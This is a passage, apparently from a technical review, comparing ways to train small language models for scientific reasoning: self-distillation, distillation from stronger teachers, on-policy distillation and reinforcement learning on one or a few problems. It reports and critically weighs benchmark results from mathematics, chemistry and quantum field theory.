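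where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one and a smaller $\beta$ lets the teacher move further from the student. The formula multiplies the probability of every right answer, relative to the wrong ones, by $e^{1/\beta}$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, only right answers remain, which gives the target distribution $q$ of rejection sampling.

Adhinarta and colleagues show that with this teacher, self-distillation would change the weights in the same direction as reinforcement learning. Because $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi^*) = \log Z - R/\beta$ and the constant drops out of the gradient,

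$$-\nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[R(y)].$$

The right side is the direction that most quickly raises the success rate. If a real teacher is close to the ideal one, the two directions should at least roughly agree.

The team measured the agreement as the cosine of the angle between two gradients, one from each method's training problems and the other from GRPO on new problems. A small step in the first gradient's direction raises the expected success rate on the new problems if the cosine is positive and lowers it if the cosine is negative. For Qwen3-8B on mathematics, GRPO's own training gradient had a cosine of +0.12, while the OPSD variants had cosines between −0.17 and −0.16. All 24 OPSD variants on Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters had negative cosines. On programming problems, SDPO had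 a cosine of −0.17 for Qwen3-8B, but for the 14-billion-parameter model the cosine was too close to zero to determine its sign.

These numbers are evidence against the theory, but they poorly predict how a trained model will perform. OPSD with a thinking teacher had a negative cosine, yet it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy with thinking off from 19.3% to at least 33%. Ordinary SFT also had a negative cosine and raised it to 50.0%. The gradients describe only the first small step from the original model, and training takes many steps. Learning to write longer chains can also be useful even if it doesn't resemble the first step reinforcement learning would take. Adhinarta and colleagues did not measure gradients on science questions, so this test does not cover the chemistry gains.

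They found that self-distillation gradients hardly varied between runs, whereas GRPO's varied a great deal. Feedback on every token therefore gives a steadier signal, as its supporters claim, but if the teacher is poor, that signal consistently moves the student in the wrong direction.

### Where self-distillation can still help

Speed is the best-supported advantage. Adhinarta and colleagues also saw SDPO improve faster than GRPO early in training on biology, chemistry and physics, though GRPO mostly caught up. A group with only a few hours on rented hardware might stop before GRPO catches up. Stopping early could also limit the harm to other skills, since SDPO's accuracy in materials science, physics and tool use tended to peak early and then decline when the model was training on a different field.

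SDFT can also be used where no verifier exists. An expert can write a good laboratory protocol or explain an unusual spectrum, but no program can reliably judge whether a new protocol or explanation is right. SDFT needs only the expert's example, while GRPO needs such a judgment for every attempt. SDFT also caused much less forgetting than SFT, the obvious alternative. The critical tests by Kim and colleagues and by Adhinarta and colleagues compared SDPO and OPSD mainly with GRPO, on problems where a verifier was available.

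Several newer methods use the teacher more cautiously. Some keep GRPO's reward to decide whether an attempt should become more likely, and use the teacher only to decide which tokens deserve most of the credit. Hübotter and colleagues tried a simple mixture of the two signals,

$$A = \lambda A_{\text{GRPO}} + (1-\lambda) A_{\text{SDPO}},$$

with $\lambda = 0.9$. On their programming problems it worked better than SDPO alone for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and slightly worse for the 8-billion-parameter one. This fits the other evidence that small models make weaker teachers. *iSDFT* (2026) objects that ordinary SDFT treats the teacher as the complete target, when it might only indicate a direction, and *Purified OPSD* (2026) aims to keep the student's way of thinking intact. Adhinarta and colleagues did not test the newer variants, so their results do not settle whether privileged information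 can improve reasoning in some other way.

Narrow gains may be all a scientist needs. A laboratory that has to predict the products of one family of reactions thousands of times doesn't need the same model to answer biology questions. It can keep the original model for everything else, or train a low-rank adapter and remove it when the task changes. Such a laboratory benefits from both the nine-point lead in chemistry and the shorter responses. But the questions must stay within the types the model trained on, and someone has to check that they do, because a model that has learned to express less doubt gives fewer signs that it can't handle a question.

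## Should a small model learn from its own reasoning or a stronger model's?

In self-distillation, the teacher's only advantage over the student is the solution in its prompt. A stronger model can solve problems that the student never solves. But its reasoning chains may be improbable for the student or too complex for it to reproduce, and then the student learns less from them than you would expect from the stronger model's scores.

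### Coverage and distance

A stronger teacher can supply correct reasoning for many more problems than the student can. Woodward and colleagues used larger models to generate quantum field theory problems. Their 7-billion-parameter student solved about 1% of the Hard test problems at least once in five attempts. At that rate, it would produce correct reasoning chains for about six of the 551 Hard training problems. With five attempts at each training problem, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, solved 113, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B solved 379.

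The drawback is that a teacher's chains are further from what the student would write. As in self-training, SFT on chains drawn from a distribution $q$ reduces the divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. When $q$ is the student's own distribution restricted to correct chains, the divergence starts at $\log(1/p(x))$, where $p(x)$ is the student's success rate. For a success rate of 25% this is 1.39, however long the chains are. If a teacher's predictions instead diverge from the student's by an average of 0.1 per token, the total over a chain of 5,000 tokens is 500. Much of the training may then go into imitating how the teacher writes, and comparatively little into getting the answer right.

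### Smaller students and simpler chains

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten student models on correct solutions to the 7,500 MATH training problems. They first compared long chains of reasoning from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, with short chains from the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B. They then compared solutions from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 teacher with those from a 3-billion-parameter one. The table shows the Qwen2.5 students' average accuracy, in per cent, on five mathematics tests.

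| Student (parameters) | Long chains | Short chains | 72-billion teacher | 3-billion teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short reasoning chains, and those with 7 billion or more did better with long ones. The Llama students also began to do better with long chains somewhere between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The larger teacher was clearly better for students with 7 billion parameters or more, and clearly worse only for the smallest student.

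The 3-billion-parameter student and the small teacher were the same model, so the student was learning from its own correct solutions. It did about as well with these as with solutions from the 72-billion-parameter model. It did better with a mixture of the two, and its average rose to 45.8% when one fifth of the solutions came from the large teacher and the rest from the student itself. The size of the gain over self-training is uncertain, because about two thirds of it comes from eight more right answers on two competitions with 70 problems in total. But accuracy on MATH, a much larger test, also rose from 60.3% to 65.8%.

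Li, Yue and colleagues suspect that small models struggle with long reasoning chains and a large teacher because they know too little about the subject. A 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics had less trouble with both than a general model of the same size. If they are right, the problem should be worse in a scientific field that the student's pre-training barely covered, but they tested only mathematics. They also found that the tokens whose ranking changed most in training were mainly stylistic, such as "wait" and "But".

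### Three teachers for quantum field theory

Woodward and colleagues found that the weakest of three teacher models produced the best student in physics. The student was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model from early 2025, which they trained on correct reasoning chains for their 1,026 Easy training problems. Before training, its accuracy (mean@5) on 80 new Easy problems was 39.4%.

| Teacher | Training problems solved | Correct chains | Average tokens per chain | Student's accuracy after SFT |
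|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 91.4% | 3,762 | about 2,000 | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 87.7% | 3,761 | about 5,200 | 58.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 96.0% | 4,456 | about 11,700 | 47.3% |
| All three together | | 11,979 | about 6,600 | 50.4% |

Qwen3-30B-A3B was a better teacher than gpt-oss-120B even though they supplied almost the same number of chains. Woodward and colleagues think this is because its chains were closest to the student's own. On the test problems, the untrained student's correct chains averaged about 3,600 tokens, and it often went back to reconsider a step. The chains from gpt-oss-120B were short and lacked this frequent backtracking, while those from Qwen3.5-122B-A10B were much longer and perhaps too complex for a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate.

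The experiment did not separate the effect of length from that of style or complexity. Shortening the longest chains and training on them again could do so. Each teacher also had only one training run, though the eight-point lead is too large to come from the randomness of the student's answers alone.

Harder problems were no better than easier ones as training data for the generated tests. On new Medium problems, a student trained on Qwen3-30B-A3B's chains for Medium problems scored 40.0%, while one trained on its chains for Easy problems scored 45.4%. On problems written by people, however, training on Medium problems or on all three sets helped more than training on Easy ones.

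### Merging and repairing chains

Training the student on all three teachers' reasoning chains, instead of only Qwen3-30B-A3B's, lowered its accuracy by eight points. Feng and colleagues' method, CoT-Evo, combines parts of several teachers' chains into one chain for each question.

CoT-Evo starts with six chains per question, drawn from DeepSeek-R1, two Qwen3 models and Llama 4 Scout. Some of these models also receive a list of relevant facts, which GPT-5 mini derives by reasoning back from the reference answer. Each chain gets a score,

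$$R = s_{\text{answer}} + 0.3\, s_{\text{length}} + 0.1\, s_{\text{facts}},$$

where $s_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The length score is 1 for a normal chain, 0.5 for an overlong one and 0 for one that is too short. A language model rates the use of facts from 1 to 5. A chain with a right answer therefore scores at least 1.1 and one with a wrong answer at most 0.8, so the answer always outweighs the other two criteria.

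Over five rounds, the method picks chains that differ from their nearest neighbours and outscore them, then changes them in one of two ways:

- **Recombination** repairs a chain with a wrong answer. A model keeps the chain up to its last reasonable step, takes facts and steps that it lacks from another chain, and continues from there.
- **Mutation** adds missing detail, deletes repetition, or uses the correct answer to diagnose the errors and write a new version.

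The highest-scoring chain for each question goes into the training set.

The Qwen3-8B student trained on these chains ordered the steps of laboratory protocols more accurately (54.4%) than one of its teachers, DeepSeek-R1 (44.8%), but less accurately than another, Qwen3-235B (62.5%). It beat every teacher at finding errors in protocols. Merging made little difference for editing molecules, where the student scored 62.5%, compared with 62.3% when trained on the best unrevised chain from any teacher and 62.9% when trained on the best single teacher's chains.

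Even without merging, choosing the best chain from all the teachers' outputs beat using one teacher on most tasks. This differs from the result in quantum field theory, perhaps because the best single teacher there solved nearly all the problems. In Feng and colleagues' data, a single teacher gave usable chains for only 35% of the chemistry questions. Picking from all the teachers raised this to 52%, and repair raised it to 70%. Using several teachers may therefore be worthwhile when no single teacher can solve most of the questions.

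Mutation contributed more than recombination. Removing mutation lowered the student's average on the biology tasks from 61.2% to 56.8%, while removing recombination lowered it to 59.1%. One form of mutation shows the model the answer, and training on chains written that way did harm in the mathematics and medical experiments. Accuracy still rose in this case, but no experts checked whether the student's individual steps became more or less reliable. The method also started from about 14,000 chemistry questions and 20,000 biology questions, with up to 21 chains for each question, so these results don't show how well it would work with a hundred questions.

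### A teacher's chains or the student's own attempts

Woodward and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter student with GRPO on the same Easy problems, so it learned only from its own attempts. The next table compares the result with SFT on Qwen3-30B-A3B's chains. Scores are mean@5 in per cent, with the gain over the untrained model in brackets.

| Test problems | Before training | SFT on the teacher's chains | GRPO on own attempts |
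|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, Easy | 39.4 | 58.4 (+19.0) | 54.1 (+14.7) |
| Generated, Medium | 26.7 | 45.4 (+18.7) | 43.2 (+16.5) |
| Generated, Hard | 0.3 | 0.5 (+0.2) | 1.2 (+0.9) |
| Adapted from physics manuscripts | 19.1 | 19.5 (+0.4) | 25.0 (+5.9) |
| Adapted from textbooks and courses | 8.8 | 10.1 (+1.3) | 14.4 (+5.6) |
| TPBench | 25.7 | 29.0 (+3.3) | 31.4 (+5.7) |

SFT did better on new Easy and Medium problems from the same generator, and GRPO did better on problems written by people. SFT on the teacher's chains also made more of the Easy problems solvable, raising pass@5 from 65.5% to 79.9%, while GRPO raised it to 71.5%. On the problems from manuscripts, pass@5 rose from 33.0% to 39.8% with GRPO and fell slightly with SFT. GRPO therefore did more than make the model reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes.

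GRPO's lead on the manuscript and textbook problems is far larger than randomness in the model's answers could explain. On TPBench, which has only 57 problems, the 2.4-point lead could be chance. TPBench is also the only private set, so it is the only one that neither model could have seen in pre-training. Woodward and colleagues doubt that earlier exposure explains the results, because GRPO gained almost the same amount on all three sets.

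The two students differed in both the source of their chains and the training method, so comparing them doesn't cleanly test whose reasoning is better to learn from. By the selected checkpoint, GRPO had used about 280,000 attempts, roughly 75 times the number of chains in the SFT set. SFT on the student's own correct chains would help separate the effect of the source from that of the method, and five attempts per training problem should have supplied about 2,000 such chains. The source would be the likelier explanation if that student had also improved on human-written problems, and the method would be likelier if it had improved only on generated ones.

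GRPO also took far more computing time than SFT, 640 GPU-hours compared with five. Generating chains from all three teachers for all three difficulty levels took another 144 GPU-hours, but a group could reuse those chains in many experiments. GRPO also failed to improve a newer student, Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Woodward and colleagues suspect that this model was already so heavily optimised that it had little room to specialise. Without any training on physics problems, it scored 69.5% on the Easy set and 38.9% on TPBench, more than the 7-billion-parameter model reached with either method. For a laboratory that mainly wants accuracy, trying a newer small model takes less computing time than either kind of training.

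### How the reasoning changed

Both methods made factual errors less common in the attempts that still failed. To find out which mistakes remained, Woodward and colleagues had gpt-oss-120B reduce each failed chain to its main steps, without rewriting them, and compare these with the reference solution. It sorted the errors into four kinds:

- **Factual** errors include misremembered physics, such as the claim that the matrix $\gamma^5$ squares to minus the identity, and misreadings of the question.
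- **Mathematical** errors include slips in algebra, such as expanding $(2x-1)^2$ to $x^2 - 2x + 1$.
- **Logical** errors are conclusions that do not follow from the steps before them.
- **Executional** errors occur when the model turns a formula into code.

Ten problems were among the 20 most improved under both methods. The table shows the results of each model's 1,000 attempts at these ten problems.

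| | Before training | GRPO | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 721 | 240 | 214 |
| Major factual errors per failed attempt | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Major mathematical errors per failed attempt | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Mathematical errors became more common per failed attempt, but their total number fell by more than half because there were far fewer failures. The fall in factual errors under GRPO is surprising, because the only physics in its reward is whether an answer is right. Training may have made the model better at retrieving facts it already had, as happened when Li, Liu and colleagues trained models on mathematics chains. Misreadings also count as factual errors, so the model may instead have read the questions more carefully.

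The error labels are also uncertain. In a check on 52 failed attempts, gpt-oss-120B labeled 17% of errors as factual, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled 10% as factual when given the same extracted steps. SFT's effect on factual errors may also be modest, since they fell only from 0.51 to 0.44 per failed attempt on the 20 problems that improved most with SFT.

The methods had different effects on backtracking, which Woodward and colleagues counted by searching for phrases such as "Wait, no" and "Let me recalculate" in 8,000 chains per model.

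| Average per chain | Before training | GRPO | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 7,148 | 7,136 | 8,361 |
| Backtracks, all chains | 24.2 | 23.9 | 14.4 |
| Backtracks, correct chains | 12.9 | 20.6 | 10.4 |
| Backtracks, incorrect chains | 31.4 | 27.7 | 19.9 |

After GRPO, the model's correct reasoning chains were longer (5,399 tokens, up from 3,594) and contained more backtracking. Woodward and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to concentrate its effort on problems it could solve. But a model that solves harder problems will have longer correct chains even if it reasons the same way as before, so comparing chains for the same problems before and after GRPO would give better evidence.

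That objection does not apply to SFT. The SFT student also solved more problems, yet it backtracked less in both correct and incorrect chains. Its incorrect chains grew from 9,406 to 12,477 tokens, which suggests it had picked up the teacher's wordiness without as much of the self-correction. It may also have learned to correct itself in words the search missed. Less self-correction could help explain why SFT did poorly on human-written problems. Kim and colleagues found a similar effect when they suppressed words of doubt, but no experiment has tested this in physics.

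### A stronger model that scores the student's attempts

On-policy distillation lets a student learn from a stronger model without copying its reasoning chains. In Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), the teacher scores each token of the student's own attempt, as in self-distillation. Here, though, the teacher is a separate model and needs no solution in its prompt. The method also needs no answer key, but it requires the teacher's token probabilities, which open-weight models provide.

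In one example, the student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher gave low scores to the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, because this followed predictably from the text before it.

The Qwen team had already used on-policy distillation to raise a model's score on AIME 2024 from 55.0% to 74.4% in about 1,800 GPU-hours. From the same starting point, reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours. Thinking Machines Lab then used on-policy distillation with about 77,000 prompts to raise an 8-billion-parameter model from 60% to 70%, after SFT on 400,000 reasoning chains. It estimates that reaching 70% through SFT alone would have taken 9 times as much computation with existing chains, or about 30 times as much if a teacher model had to generate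 them. Both estimates are based on SFT needing two million prompts, a number extrapolated from smaller runs.

Those experiments used a lot of data, but the method can also reuse a single prompt. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning on a mathematics dataset, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy was trained on one calculus problem, with 256 attempts in each of 20 steps, and roughly matched its teacher on AIME 2024. The copy is less likely to memorise the answer when the problem is repeated this way, because the teacher scores every token of 5,120 different attempts.

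*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (2026) extended the test to six pairs of students and teachers in mathematics, programming, instruction following and tool use. Training on a problem the student never solved worked as well as training on one it always solved. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which uses the project as a case study, reports that one prompt closed 69% of the gap between student and teacher and produced 87% of the gain from the full data, which in mathematics meant 17,000 prompts. Attempts at a single problem also exposed the student to about 70% of the kinds of situation it met in full training.

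In the Thinking Machines experiment, the teacher had already learned from a full dataset, and the single prompt served only to transfer what it had learned to the student. These results therefore do not mean that a laboratory can create a physics expert from one physics problem. The method suits a laboratory that has few problems but can find an open model that already solves them well.

A higher-scoring teacher can still fail to improve the student. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found two conditions for success. The first is that teacher and student reason in similar ways. When two 4-billion-parameter teachers had similar accuracy, a 1.7-billion-parameter student learned more from the one whose most probable tokens overlapped more with its own. Fine-tuning the student on some of the teacher's reasoning chains before distillation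 can make the two models reason more similarly.

The second condition is that the teacher has learned something the student's training did not cover. A 1.5-billion-parameter model gained little from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same data, but much more from a version of that larger model with further reinforcement learning. When the small model had itself been through reinforcement learning, learning from the original 7-billion-parameter model lowered its performance to its earlier level, even though the teacher had scored slightly higher than the student at the outset.

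An earlier version of the student can serve as a teacher to restore abilities the student lost in training. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and general chat. Accuracy on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but instruction following fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation with the original Qwen3-8B as teacher then brought instruction following back to 83% and raised accuracy on the company questions to 41%. A laboratory could use the same method after training a model on the laboratory's reports.

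### Specialists that teach a general model

If no good teacher exists for a scientific task, reinforcement learning can create one. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* did this for ether0, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons in ordinary language and answers with molecules or reactions. The project used 640,730 problems, so it is not an example of training on very little data. Its training had four stages:

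1. DeepSeek-R1 wrote chains for some of the problems, and the untrained base model summarised them. The base model then trained on 14,021 of these shortened chains.
2. Seven copies of the resulting model each practised one group of related tasks with GRPO and became specialists.
3. The team collected 186,010 correct chains from the specialists' training runs and fine-tuned one general model on them, together with the chains from the first stage.
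4. The general model practised all the tasks with GRPO.

DeepSeek-R1 solved fewer than 1% of the problems in many tasks, so the team kept its reasoning chains even when the answers were wrong. The chains mainly showed the model how to write out its reasoning, and most of the skill came from the specialists' own attempts. The specialists suited the general model as teachers because all of them were trained from the same base model. After the third stage, the general model was worse than the specialists at some tasks, such as changing a molecule's solubility, but the final practice made up the difference.

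ether0 reached 70% accuracy at predicting reaction products after 46,000 training examples. Molecular Transformer, a specialised model, scored 64.1% after training on nearly 480,000 reactions. When retrained from scratch on ether0's roughly 60,000 reactions, it scored less than 30%. This shows that a pre-trained language model can need fewer task examples than a specialised model, but the comparison doesn't count the language model's pre-training text.

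The final stage alone used 384 GPUs for four days, or about 37,000 GPU-hours, nearly 60 times as many as the GRPO run in quantum field theory. The smallest task, on molecules that change shape in light, had 23 questions, but its specialist model trained on them together with nearly 16,000 other multiple-choice questions. A chemist with 23 questions and no related data could not repeat that step. After the intensive training, the model could no longer hold a conversation or follow general instructions.

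## Can practice on one or a few problems be enough?

A chemist's 23 questions offer little variety, but a model can attempt each one thousands of times. RLVR trains the model on these attempts, so each round provides new training text even when the question stays the same. By contrast, SFT on one solved example repeats the same target until the model memorises it.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained on just one problem. They filled each batch with 128 copies of it and sampled eight attempts per copy, so each step produced 1,024 attempts. GRPO provides no training signal when all eight attempts in a group are right or all are wrong, so the model must already solve the problem some of the time.

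### One problem about wind on a sail

The problem they studied most closely is an algebra question about wind pressure on a sail. The pressure is proportional to the sail's area and to the cube of the wind speed, $P = kAV^3$. One measurement gives $k = 1/256$, and the model has to find the wind speed for a second one. The correct answer is $\sqrt[3]{2048} \approx 12.70$ miles per hour, but the answer key says 12.8. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, already gave the correct answer of 12.7 in 58% of attempts and the key's 12.8 in 6%.

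The table shows its percentage accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and its average across six mathematics tests. The other single problem is about a line that cuts a circle.

| Training | MATH500 | Six tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| None, sail problem with a solution in the prompt | 59.0 | 25.5 |
| 1,209 problems, reward for answer format only | 65.0 | 28.7 |
| Only the last step, "calculate $\sqrt[3]{2048}$" | 65.4 | 30.0 |
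| Sail problem | 72.8 | 35.0 |
| Circle problem | 73.6 | 35.7 |
| Both problems | 74.8 | 36.6 |
| 1,209 problems, including both | 73.6 | 35.9 |

Much of the gain came from learning to finish an answer properly. About 40% of the untrained model's responses on MATH500 ended in repeated text, and rewarding any answer in the required format, right or wrong, produced almost two thirds of the average gain from training on the sail problem. The rest of the gain is harder to attribute to formatting. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat worked examples in the prompt, which need no training, and training on the sail problem beat them by 9.5 points.

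The model solved the sail problem almost every time before step 100, yet its average test score rose by another 3.4 points by step 1,540. With the circle problem, the score rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Wang and colleagues attribute these later gains to rare failures. Their training includes an entropy bonus, which keeps the attempts varied by favouring a wider spread of probability over tokens. At 99.5% accuracy, about five of the 128 groups of attempts in a step still contain a wrong one. In a group with seven right attempts and one wrong, the wrong attempt has an advantage of −2.65 and each right one +0.38, so training strongly discourages the wrong attempt. Wang and colleagues suggest that the solved problem then limits exploration, because training penalises any new way of writing that breaks the known solution.

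After about 1,400 training steps, or 1.4 million attempts, the model's reasoning on the sail problem turned into multilingual gibberish mixed with correct steps. Its reasoning on test problems stayed readable, and its accuracy on them stayed high.

Ablations, which remove or change one part of the training at a time, showed that the reward accounted for most of the improvement. GRPO's reward term alone brought MATH500 accuracy to 71.8%, compared with 74.8% for the full loss. The entropy bonus without any reward still reached 63.4%, close to the result from rewarding format alone. Correcting the answer key to 12.7 made little difference (73.4%). A wrong key of 4, which the model could learn to produce, gave 57.0%, lower than the 64.4% from an absurd number that the model never guessed.

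Training on most of the other problems, one at a time, also raised the MATH500 score by at least 28 points. The two exceptions were a problem with a wrong answer key, which added 18 points, and one that was too hard, which added 9. Both helped less because the model almost never earned a reward on them. The starting model mattered more than the choice of problem. Training on one problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on six tests from 22.4% to 40.2%, but raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's only from 17.5% to 19.0%. Training on all 1,209 problems brought the Llama model only to 19.8%.

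### From mathematics to science questions

Some of the improvement carried over to science. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score rose from 48.0% to 52.0% after training on the sail problem and to 55.8% after training on the circle problem. Training on all 1,209 problems lowered the score to 42.2%.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *One Sample to Rule Them All*, looked for a single training problem that would improve a model's performance in many subjects. Their best one, written by a language model, was to calculate how many photons of violet light it takes to break all the hydrogen bonds in a short piece of DNA. After 140 training steps on it, Qwen2.5-7B's scores rose from 4.4% to 20.6% in physics, from 4.4% to 15.7% in chemistry and from 5.1% to 54.2% in biology. Its average over all subjects was 30.8%, compared with 25.0% after training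 on 1,389 selected mathematics problems.

The low starting scores make these gains look larger than they are. The untrained model scored 5.1% in biology, below the 10% expected from guessing on a ten-option exam, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Putting one mathematics problem in the prompt raised its biology score to 40.3% without any training. The best such prompts reached only 11.2% in physics and 9.8% in chemistry, so training contributed more in those subjects.

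The DNA problem also has a wrong answer key. The fragment has 30 hydrogen bonds, which take $9.96 \times 10^{-19}$ joules to break at the energies given. Two photons supply only $9.94 \times 10^{-19}$ joules, so the correct answer is three photons, not two. The key was the answer that several strong models agreed on, and they apparently all rounded 2.005 photons down. A problem with a wrong answer can hardly have taught the model much photochemistry, so the gain probably came from improvements in how it works through problems.

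### Stopping at the peak

Cai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-at-Criticality in Large Language Models for Quantum Field Theory and Beyond*, chose tasks that a model is unlikely to have practised in pre-training. The first was adding seven-digit numbers in base 7, where digits run from 0 to 6. They used a method closely related to GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on a single sum, 6454502 + 1214210 = 11002012. The prompt spelled out the whole procedure, so the model only had to learn to carry it out.

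Accuracy on the training sum stayed low and then jumped. Accuracy on 128 new sums peaked around the jump at about 7%, or nine sums. It fell with further training, although the model still solved the training sum every time. Cai and colleagues call the jump a critical point and propose stopping there. They also report that careful further training near the peak raised accuracy on new sums.

Their second task comes from the physics of many interacting particles, such as electrons in a metal, at a given temperature. Physicists write the answer as a series of Feynman diagrams, each of which stands for one way the particles can interact. At a fixed temperature, only certain evenly spaced frequencies occur, called Matsubara frequencies, and every closed loop in a diagram requires a sum over all of them. The sum has infinitely many terms, but a standard method from complex analysis turns it into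 a short formula. For one loop with two particles,

$$\sum_{\nu} \frac{1}{(\nu + x_0)(\nu + \nu' + x_1)} = \beta\,\frac{f(-x_0) - f(-x_1)}{\nu' + x_1 - x_0}, \qquad f(x) = \frac{1}{e^{\beta x} + 1}.$$

Here $\nu$ runs over the allowed frequencies, $\nu'$ is a fixed outside frequency with $e^{\beta\nu'} = 1$, $x_0$ and $x_1$ are energies, and $\beta$ is the inverse temperature in energy units. With two loops, one sum is nested inside another, and the result of the first feeds into the second. An algebra program can check whether a final formula is equivalent to the known one, so the task has a reliable verifier.

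Cai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in three stages, aiming to stop each near its critical point:

1. The model practised on diagrams with no loop or one loop. Its success rate on the "sunrise" diagram, a hard two-loop case, went from undetectable to about 0.01%.
2. It practised on the sunrise diagram alone and reached about 50%. On other two-loop diagrams it went from almost nothing to about 5%.
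3. It practised on all diagrams with up to two loops.

| Accuracy (%) | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 45.0 | 18.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| After stage 1 | 90.2 | 25.5 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| After stage 3 | 97.5 | 56.9 | 9.5 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, no training on the task | 47.8 | 25.5 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, no training on the task | 12.5 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

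The 56.9% accuracy was on diagrams the model had trained on. The evidence for transfer is the tenfold rise in accuracy, from 0.9% to 9.5%, on three-loop sums it had never seen, though it still failed about nine times in ten. The larger models had no practice on these sums, so the comparison with them shows the value of practice but not how much they would have gained from the same training.

### Is the jump a phase transition?

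Cai and colleagues explain the peak with a small model borrowed from physics. They treat reasoning as a random walk through a network of 8,000 "concepts", each linked to five others. The walk starts at the question and succeeds if it reaches the answer within 200 steps. The probability of moving from concept $i$ to a neighbour $j$ is

$$\pi_\theta(j \mid i) = \frac{\theta_{ij}}{\sum_k \theta_{ik}},$$

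and training strengthens the links used by walks that earn more than the average reward. Success in this network also jumps suddenly. At the jump, the lengths of the walks vary most, and long walks become rarer only slowly, in proportion to $L^{-0.16}$ for length $L$. Physicists see similar fluctuations at continuous phase transitions, for example when liquid helium becomes a superfluid. After the jump, nearly all walks follow one short route. Cai and colleagues conclude that a model generalises best at the point where it has found a route but still explores others.

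The network reproduces the jump in training accuracy, but it has only one question and one answer, so it contains no unseen problems on which a peak could appear. The slow decline in lengths is also a measurement on the network, not on the language model. And a sudden jump doesn't require a phase transition. Suppose that a single number controls the model's success rate $p$ through the usual S-shaped (logistic) function. As explained earlier, GRPO with large groups raises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, which gives

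$$\frac{dp}{dt} \propto \big[p(1-p)\big]^{3/2}.$$

Progress at $p = 50\%$ is then about 127 times as fast as at 1%, so accuracy stays flat for a long time and then rises quickly. The idea of stopping early doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

Choosing the right checkpoint requires problems outside the training set. A program can generate as many base-7 sums as needed, but a laboratory with only 20 problems would have to hold some of them back. If it held back ten and the model attempted each once, a model with a 7% success rate would score zero about half the time. Repeated attempts give a steadier estimate for those ten problems, though the ten may not represent the rest. The best score among many checkpoints will also be partly due to luck, so an unbiased final score requires another set of problems.

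### Where one problem is not enough

The sail problem had no such narrow peak, probably because the model already had the skills that its test problems required. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested this explanation by repeating one-example training with two models on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. In the table, SynLogic is a collection of logic puzzles, and each question in Operation defines a new mathematical operation for the model to apply. The middle column gives the range over three runs, each on one or two problems.

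| Accuracy (%) | Before | One or two problems | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8 | 58.7–65.2 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | 60.4–69.2 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 0.8–2.4 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH500 | 32.5 | 30.3–33.1 | 38.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Operation | 60.4 | 69.2–73.6 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SynLogic | 0.8 | 0.8 | 21.0 |

Training on one problem helped only where the model's pass@k was already high. With the full training set, both models learned to solve logic puzzles even though they started near zero. A large set probably contains some puzzles that the model can occasionally solve, and practice on those helps it solve others.

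Qwen's starting success rate on the selected logic puzzle was zero, so the model could not learn from that puzzle. Wu and colleagues therefore tried two more, which Qwen initially solved in 5 of 16 and 1 of 16 attempts. It soon learned both and improved on new puzzles of the same type, but not on other types. The base-7 result fits this pattern, since training on one sum helped with other sums. A chemist who trains a model on one kind of calculation should expect better results on that kind and little improvement on others, unless the model was already good at them.

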